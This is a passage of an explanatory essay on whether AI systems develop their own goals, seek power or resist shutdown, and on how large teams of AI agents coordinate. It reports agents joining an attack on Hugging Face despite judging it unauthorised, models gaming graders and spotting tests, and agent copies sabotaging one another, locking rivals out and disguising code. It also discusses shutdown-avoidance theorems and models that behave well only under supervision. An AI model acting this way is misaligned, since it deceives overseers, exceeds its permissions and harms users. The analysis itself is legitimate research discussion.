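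Some of the newer evidence addresses the criticism. Much earlier work used invented scenarios, and Anthropic describes the misbehaviour in its simulations as early warning signs and "not real-world incidents", but nobody staged the attack on Hugging Face. Højmark and colleagues compared opposite conditions, included a control and ran hundreds of trials. These improvements strengthen the evidence for overreach and reward-seeking, but the evidence for lasting goals is still mostly a handful of striking notes.

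There is also some evidence against lasting goals. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, and a lasting goal should not depend so heavily on those conditions.

Someone who expects machines to develop goals nobody gave them can reply that a capable one would behave well wherever it expected supervision. Højmark and colleagues allow that a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification while it waits for a chance to do something else, and their method can't distinguish the two. The reply is logically sound, but it makes good and bad behaviour equally compatible with a hidden goal, so a sceptic can fairly ask what observation would count against it. One could test what a model does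 when it believes that nobody will ever grade the result, but this is hard to arrange because models increasingly recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues found some that noticed the conflict between grader and user, concluded that it was a trap, and sided with the user.

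## Would an AI with its own goals seek power over people?

The fourth step of the argument from human achievement is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek power. Collecting keys is a harmless goal in itself, but a machine that picked it up would become dangerous if the goal led it to seek control over the places where keys are, or over the people who might stop it.

Ngo distinguishes three ways AIs could gain power over people. They could seek it as a means to other goals, want it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming for it, for instance because people gave it to them. Whether people give AIs power depends more on the people than on what the AIs want.

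An AI would desire power for its own sake only if certain kinds of training produced that desire. It could grow out of a habit of gathering resources or, Ngo suggests, out of competition, since systems trained to outcompete each other in a small setting might keep trying to do so in a large one. The possibility that an AI would seek power as a means to other goals has received much more attention because the argument for it, if sound, applies to almost any goal.

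### Power as a means to other goals

In a 2008 paper called "The basic AI drives", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that we should expect an intelligent machine to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about what it ultimately wants. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their chance of success for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations. He added better technology to Omohundro's list. Later writers grouped most of the items as forms of power.

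Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that intelligence and final goals are independent. However intelligent a machine was, its only final goal could be to calculate digits of pi. It would still have a use for more computers, and it might regard people as a threat to its electricity supply. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such machines to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

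Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's wording counts anything that makes success more likely. But Ngo argues that goals usually come with unstated limits. A person who wants a cup of coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anybody does. Part of the reason is the cost, but most people also don't think of themselves as maximising the probability of coffee. They just want a coffee, and would give up if getting one required world peace. Ngo thinks an AI's goals could easily be like this. Power would then be useful to the AI in theory but never part of its plans, so he restricts the argument to agents that have large-scale goals and will pursue them to extreme conclusions.

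### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to answer part of this question mathematically. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

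Suppose an agent must choose between permanent shutdown and a hall that leads to three rooms, any one of which it can enter and stay in forever. In the long run, only where it ends up matters. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four.

The proof doesn't need any particular set of rewards. It takes a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the rewards around.

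| Goal | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Shut down |
| Shutdown and A swapped | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and B swapped | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and C swapped | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

Every goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four rewards, 18 favour staying on. With 99 rooms instead of three, only one goal in a hundred would favour shutdown.

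Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the options one action leads to include a copy of all the options another leads to, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. (The result has technical conditions, mostly to ensure that the two sets of options are separate.) It follows that agents maximising their average reward over time tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to walk into a ghost, because a dead player can't reach anything else.

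They also defined power, as the average amount of reward an agent could get from a state if its goal were unknown:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and E is an average over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

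The word "most" is the weak point, because Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. If a company rewards its system for accepting shutdown, a goal that is one in four by this count could become nearly certain in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also assume that the world is finite and that the agent can observe all of it and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

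### From ideal agents to trained ones

A trained system is never optimal, and it may not want what its developers rewarded, as the key-collecting agent showed. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore dropped the assumption of optimality and proved a similar result for any decision-maker that is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. The result doesn't apply to an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

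Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game about exploring a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning program, never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have sent it to the rest of the temple. A later program, Go-Explore, was much better at exploring, and different rewards could probably have sent it to many different places. There are far more places outside the first room than inside it, so most rewards would have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable systems will therefore tend to seek power.

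But developers want training to be retargetable because it lets them choose what a system does. If they can train a system towards almost any outcome, they can also train it towards outcomes where it accepts shutdown. The tendency Turner and Tadepalli describe is a worry mainly if developers choose badly or if training doesn't instil the goal they chose. Turner and Tadepalli list an AI whose goals match human interests as a case where their result is no cause for concern.

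*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the possibility that training instils a goal the developers did not intend. It assumes that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This is a more realistic picture of how an unintended goal could lead to power-seeking, since the maze agent's rewards were also consistent with more than one goal. Developers could include shutdown in training to rule out some of the goals that lead an agent to avoid it, but they could not include every situation in which a system might have the choice.

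### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the starting claim of Bostrom's thesis, that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, may be true, but says it doesn't follow that agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

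Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Thorstad pursues money in the modest sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people would seek great wealth at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument works only if a wide range of AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim "catastrophic goal pursuit" and argues that nobody has established it.

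One common argument that AIs would seek power over people is that they will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that nobody would need to fear a trivial misalignment, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed any harm to people. He accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. For example, researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he says no known example is close to being as severe as the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

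He also has three objections to the theorem about shutdown. The most straightforward is that showing an AI would resist shutdown doesn't show that it would try to disempower people. An AI that was trying to disempower people would have a reason to resist, but an AI might also resist because it wanted to stay on to help people or save the whales. This is correct, but the theorem still has some importance, because the ability to switch a machine off is one of the main advantages its developers have over it.

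His next objection is that a trick could reverse the result. The trick replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the group. If Dreamland has seven states and there are still three rooms, the same counting implies that seven goals in ten favour Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could solve the problem by offering every AI a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states no longer predicts what agents will do.

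The second answer is surely right, and it seriously weakens the counting argument, though it weakens the informal version less. An agent that wants to calculate pi has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because no digits get calculated in either. That reason comes from the content of the goal, and it would apply to any agent with ambitions in the outside world, however one divided up the states. But anyone who relies on it has to argue that AIs will have such ambitions, which the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

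Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he could help an old woman across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping far above the rest. Shuffling his values among the four actions would make him favour a crime in three quarters of cases. But that fraction doesn't show how likely he is to commit a crime, or how easily he could have turned out to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligent AI with reasonable training data and some capacity for moral learning would be unlikely to end up with an arbitrary rearrangement of good values.

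This is his best objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is reassuring to the extent that training resembles a good upbringing. Krakovna and Kramar's result suggests that the counting argument still has some force for choices that training has left open, and the objection is strongest for choices that training has covered well.

### Knowing what people value

Thorstad's confidence about training rests largely on language models' understanding of morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with that one aim. It proposed sensible research strategies. When he suggested giving people tumours, it refused and explained that its purpose would be to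 save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm.

This is a good reply to stories in which a machine causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally. Language models generally understand what people mean, and a developer doesn't have to write out human values as a formula. But the believers worry mainly about a machine that understands what people mean but has different goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a misaligned system might follow human preferences only while it expected its supervisors to penalise it for doing otherwise, and might seek power more openly after training. Such a system would give the same answer about the tumours as one that cared about the patients.

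Evidence from current models partly supports this reply. Whether the late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, though it presumably understood promises equally well in both cases. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that their actions were arguably unauthorised but carried on. Thorstad also says that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake, but the small OpenAI model on the grid still sometimes picked up a useless key.

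Understanding and motivation do seem connected, though. A system can't act on a value it doesn't understand, and some agents at Hugging Face refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. None of the cases involves a model seeking lasting power over people. They show that moral understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not how often or how badly a system that has it will misbehave.

### What a randomly chosen goal would lead to

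Two other philosophers have asked what would follow if an AI's goals were random. Random goals are the most favourable case for Bostrom's thesis, since he says we shouldn't assume anything about what a superintelligence wants.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her desires better than another, that she is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and that learning how she feels about one world gives us no information about how she feels about the rest. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, if she wants to calculate pi and has a chance to turn humanity's atoms into computers, she might take it, or she might prefer not to take time away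 from calculating.

Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results averages out the ones Sia would love and the ones she would hate, so it is less likely to be the best of several. If we also assume that her desires follow a bell curve, the spread in how much she might value an option is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. The spread for an option with four equally likely results is therefore half the spread for an option with one certain result.

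Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple decisions. If she changed them, she would later act on the new ones, which might not suit what she wants now. Gallow finds this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But the 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

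The remaining bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose among the prizes still to come. She will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the others. The agent at the fork stays on for the same reason. But Gallow denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose one option is safe but ends the game, and the other is a round of Russian roulette that gives Sia another choice if she survives. She will tend to choose roulette. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

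The result about one-off decisions weakens Bostrom's argument less than it first appears to, because resources and survival are supposed to be useful for what they let an agent do later, and no later choices follow a one-off decision. The roulette example is also unusual, since death is usually what ends an agent's choices. Gallow is more convincing on the broader point that one can't predict what an agent will do from the benefits of power alone. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, yet few try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure.

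Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. Tarsney considers an agent that faces a series of choices and always maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's goals come from a random process that favours no outcome and rules out no set of preferences, except that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, including those that are only probable. How likely the agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions depends on what "wider" means.

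| What makes position A more powerful than position B | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| A allows everything B does, and something more | More likely to choose A than B |
| A extends what B allows in every direction, as extra money might | Almost certain to choose A |
| A allows everything B does and more, once one swaps some outcomes for others | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends what B allows in every direction, once one swaps some outcomes for others | More likely to choose A than B |

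If more power would help the agent get whatever it wants, as in the second row, the agent will also give something up or take some risk to gain it. Tarsney treats survival as a form of power in this sense, because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, as a dead one does, but can also act.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, which may make it impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6, while an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2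 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem, so in many situations we can't predict whether an agent will seek a given kind of power without knowing something about its goals.

The problem mostly disappears when near-absolute power is within reach. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be worth gaining for an agent with nearly any goal, unless the agent was already doing very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. So Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict a lot about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, and perhaps rather little about one living among many rivals of similar strength.

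More power for one agent also needn't mean less for another. If a group of friends all want mushrooms on their pizza, and each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, then each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An AI with no interest in what people want would probably come into conflict with them this way, but Tarsney doesn't try to show that future AIs will have such goals. An AI might also dislike seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Developers, however, would be trying to learn about those preferences.

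### What the human record shows

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the case for expecting AI to seek power depends on power being useful, not on machines resembling people. This is its answer to sceptics who sometimes say that people seek power because evolution made them that way, and that machines will have no such history. The report takes more seriously the related objection that AI developers, unlike evolution, would be trying to avoid producing power-seekers, and that this may not be very hard.

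The human record fits Thorstad's view in one respect. Nearly everyone would benefit from more power, but very few people try to dominate others. People care about their families and neighbours, many prefer a quiet life, and almost none have a realistic chance of ruling anything. Tarsney's result suggests that the lack of opportunity may matter a great deal. It is hard to tell from history how much, because most people who have come close to absolute power inherited it or fought for it, and those who fought for it are hardly a representative sample of humanity. An AI far more capable than people would have the opportunity that most people lack.

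Organisations can gradually gain power while pursuing something else. The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 to trade with Asia, and two centuries later it governed much of India with its own army. Territory and soldiers had become useful for making money. But most trading companies have never conquered anything, so a desire for profit isn't enough to lead to conquest. The company also needed weak opponents and a government at home that let it continue.

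If there were many AI systems with different goals, a small minority that sought power could be enough to cause trouble, because those who seek power tend to end up with more of it than those who don't. If most systems were copies of one model, they would probably share its inclinations. Rare exceptions would then be much less of a concern if the developer got that model right, but a mistake in it would probably affect most systems at once.

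Humans came to dominate other species even though few people wanted to. As Ngo points out, it was enough that many people extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly farther. Most of them, like the farmer in Bostrom's gorilla comparison, had nothing against the animals they displaced.

This exposes a gap in Thorstad's argument. He asks whether AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but most farmers sought no such power over wolves and still crowded them out by taking land. A large population of machines, each seeking only the land, energy or money its own work required, could do the same to people without any of them seeking to rule. The machines would have to give people's interests about as little weight as farmers gave to wolves', and people would have to let them keep expanding. Wolves had no way to change what farmers wanted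 or to limit how much land they took.

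## Can AI systems run large projects together without human direction?

AI systems could displace people, as farmers displaced wolves, only if they could do an enormous amount of work together without human direction. Teams of AI agents made some progress towards this in 2026. A team of about 10,000 agents solved a famous mathematics problem in less than four days, and smaller teams rewrote two very difficult proofs so that a computer could check every step. But people chose these goals, and a computer could check whether the agents had reached them. Agents have done much worse at work that computers can't check.

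### How many copies there could be

Once a developer has trained an AI, copying it takes almost no time. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that soon after an AI is clever enough to take over the world with a million copies, it will have a million copies. They estimate that 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running simultaneously in August 2025, which suggests that having enough copies would not be the obstacle, though they acknowledge that such copies aren't all working together.

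Copies can also share training. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff switched thousands of agents to a better-trained version of their model in the middle of a project. No employer can retrain its whole human workforce overnight.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated how many human-level AIs a developer could run. He assumed that training the first one would take 10^30 calculations and that running a copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

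10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system that can do whatever a person can do working remotely, so it uses the hardware a developer might have in the 2030s. Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but his figure for the computing power needed to run the system is a tenth of her central estimate. Using her estimate would reduce the population to about 30 million, which is still far more than any company employs.

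Karnofsky assumes that these AIs would coordinate. He suggests in a footnote that they might open email accounts and write to each other. But being able to communicate may not be enough, since people find large organisations hard to run even with email.

### Why organising them is hard

Among 10,000 agents there are about 50 million pairs, and an agent that tried to keep up with all the others would have no time for anything else. Human organisations deal with this through hierarchy. If each manager has ten reports, 10,000 workers need four layers of managers, with 1,000 in the lowest layer, then 100, 10 and one. Those 1,111 managers and the workers are connected by 11,110 reporting lines, compared with 50 million pairs without a hierarchy.

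The drawback is that messages take more steps to arrive. A message between two workers in distant branches goes up four levels and down four. If each of those eight handovers garbles 5 per cent of messages, about a third will arrive garbled, since 0.95^8 is about 0.66.

AI teams have had trouble both with and without a hierarchy. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on one piece of software. Its early teams had no managers. To stop two agents from changing the same thing at once, Cursor made each agent lock what it was working on. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of the experiments, agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. A looser system was less fragile, but the agents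 avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits because none was responsible for the whole. Cursor did better when some agents planned and others carried out the plans. Its teams went on to write more than a million lines of code.

Whether extra agents help depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 set-ups with equal computing budgets. Adding agents improved performance on tasks that split into separate parts, but could make it much worse on tasks where each step depended on the one before. A formula based on the number of agents, how they communicated, the model's ability and the type of task accounted for about half the variation in results.

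Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum and looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Agents working separately found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of them were outside the areas the separate agents had been told to search. In the areas that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team did show some ability to organise itself, since its members built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw despite receiving the same instructions.

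Work on a computer game is harder to divide, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their controls made no sense. Making one agent the chief executive hardly helped. Teams running an older model, Opus 4.6, proposed 980 changes in one set of runs, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running some newer models got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, shared files and still finished most of the changes they proposed.

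Even small groups can fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of people make the same mistake, and tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

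Copies also tend to have the same ideas, which limits their value as a collective brain. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similar agents can also all make the same bad decision. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, they all tried to get ahead by submitting requests constantly, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and from different developers to vary more.

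### Three projects in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, OpenAI set its newest model to work on all the remaining ones. Staff divided the agents into groups and told some to try to prove that infinite speeds were impossible and others to try to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged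 the groups to try different approaches, then used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of help, found its proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or very roughly 36,000 words, so most of what they wrote was probably working rather than conversation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents' approach owed a great deal to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown how to build such a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, but only with a force that was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related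 problems with models from OpenAI and others, has suggested that the company may have benefited from his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each if an agent-hour equalled an hour of human work. The true total is probably lower, because staff moved agents onto the problem during the run. The comparison with human work is also loose. An agent can write about 100,000 words in an hour, far more than any mathematician, but thousands of similar agents are likely to repeat each other's work. And 440 mathematicians could not necessarily have solved the problem in a year, since people often have to wait for one another's ideas. Cost may be a better measure. Quanta Magazine quotes an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck of several million dollars for the computing,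 which works out at less than ten dollars per agent-hour.

The second project was to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had since been trying to rewrite it in Lean, which they expected to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that people learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formal checking can now do.

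Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The AI agents worked out nearly everything else. They checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which exposed several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its plan after another pointed out an error. The agents were worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

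DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that earlier attempts collapsed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. Peng's group at Columbia University built a platform, also called Prove2Me, that mapped each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on without remembering the whole project or asking anyone.

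In November, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the project with a newer model, without Prove2Me or any direction from researchers during the run. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and they all claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But the researchers gave them more help at the start, including some of the planning. The agents received 60 statements to prove, which broke the theorem into milestones, along with 47 results from the earlier run and a one-sentence sketch of the route.

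The third project, described in Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), concerned the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a kind of symmetry. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985) put the human proof at 15,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, describe that proof as the work of several generations of mathematicians in many countries, who had to rely heavily on trust because it was so large. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff produced a version that a computer could check. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

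| Project | Who chose the goal | Who directed the work | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour | Staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups; agents did the mathematics | Lean, after 17 more hours of work by another model |
| Fermat, August | An Anthropic researcher | Mostly the agents, with occasional priorities from the researcher | Lean, plus a program that compared the theorem with its standard wording |
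| Fermat, rerun | Anthropic's researchers, with 60 statements to prove | A lead agent | Lean, through an automatic grader |
| Finite simple groups | Axiom Math | Axiom's staff | A proof checker |

An automatic proof checker makes a project much easier to organise because it stops mistakes from accumulating. If agents prove a theorem correctly in 98 per cent of attempts and try again after each failure, they need an average of about 1.02 attempts per theorem. Agents also don't have to trust each other, because anyone can build on a result that the checker has accepted. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they meant.

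Software sometimes allows similar checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines for about $20,000 in computing costs, without active human intervention. The compiler could build Linux, a large operating system, and a team can check this by running the compiler.

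### Work without an answer key

Companies can't check their decisions the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Managers may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and even then they may not know why it worked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

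In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could matter a great deal in a large team, because if models checked each other's reports and shared it, a thousand checkers might approve the same mediocre report.

To measure how long a task AI systems can handle, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the human completion time at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a person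 a day or more.

If horizons kept doubling every seven months from that 2025 figure, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2031, after about eleven doublings. If they doubled every four months, they would get there around the end of 2028. But METR's tasks have clearer criteria for success than running a business does, so a model's horizon for running a business could be much shorter. These horizons also assume a success rate of only 50%, and a manager who failed at half of her year-long projects might run out of money before the others paid off.

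In *Project Vend*, a 2025 test by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a very small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some to send payment to an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A second trial later that year used newer models and gave them better records and stricter procedures. The business mostly stopped losing money, but adding another AI as chief executive did little to help.

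These trials used models that are now well out of date, so they are poor evidence of what an AI shopkeeper could do today. But they show that some of the people an AI deals with want to take advantage of it, a difficulty that doesn't arise in mathematics.

The company in Byrnes's test would take in about $2.7 million a day, and no AI system is known to have come close to building one like it without human help. The mathematics projects were impressively large by any company's standards, but they lasted days or weeks, and people decided what was worth doing before the agents began.

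In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes much of the engineering around language models as a workaround for the learning method he thinks they lack. A platform like Prove2Me fits that description. The rerun is modest evidence against him, since a better model needed only an ordinary database instead of the platform. He could reply that the agents still began with a human list of milestones. A more telling experiment would give a thousand agents some money and a year, and let them decide what to do.

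### Whether copies would cooperate

Much of managing a company consists of getting people with different interests to work towards the same end. Copies of a single AI could still have this problem, even though their training is identical. Identical twins who each want to win the same race have the same desire, but only one can satisfy it. Similarly, if training taught a model to seek high scores for its own work, each copy would seek a high score for itself. Copies would be natural allies only if they all sought the same state of the world, such as one with as many keys as possible.

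Anthropic's experiments show how easily copies of an AI model can become rivals. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked out the rest.

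The assignment mattered more here than the shared training. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble in more ordinary situations, where each user had an agent and the agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Agents overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people, and larger teams tended to stall. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when agents shared a budget, and stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with food orders.

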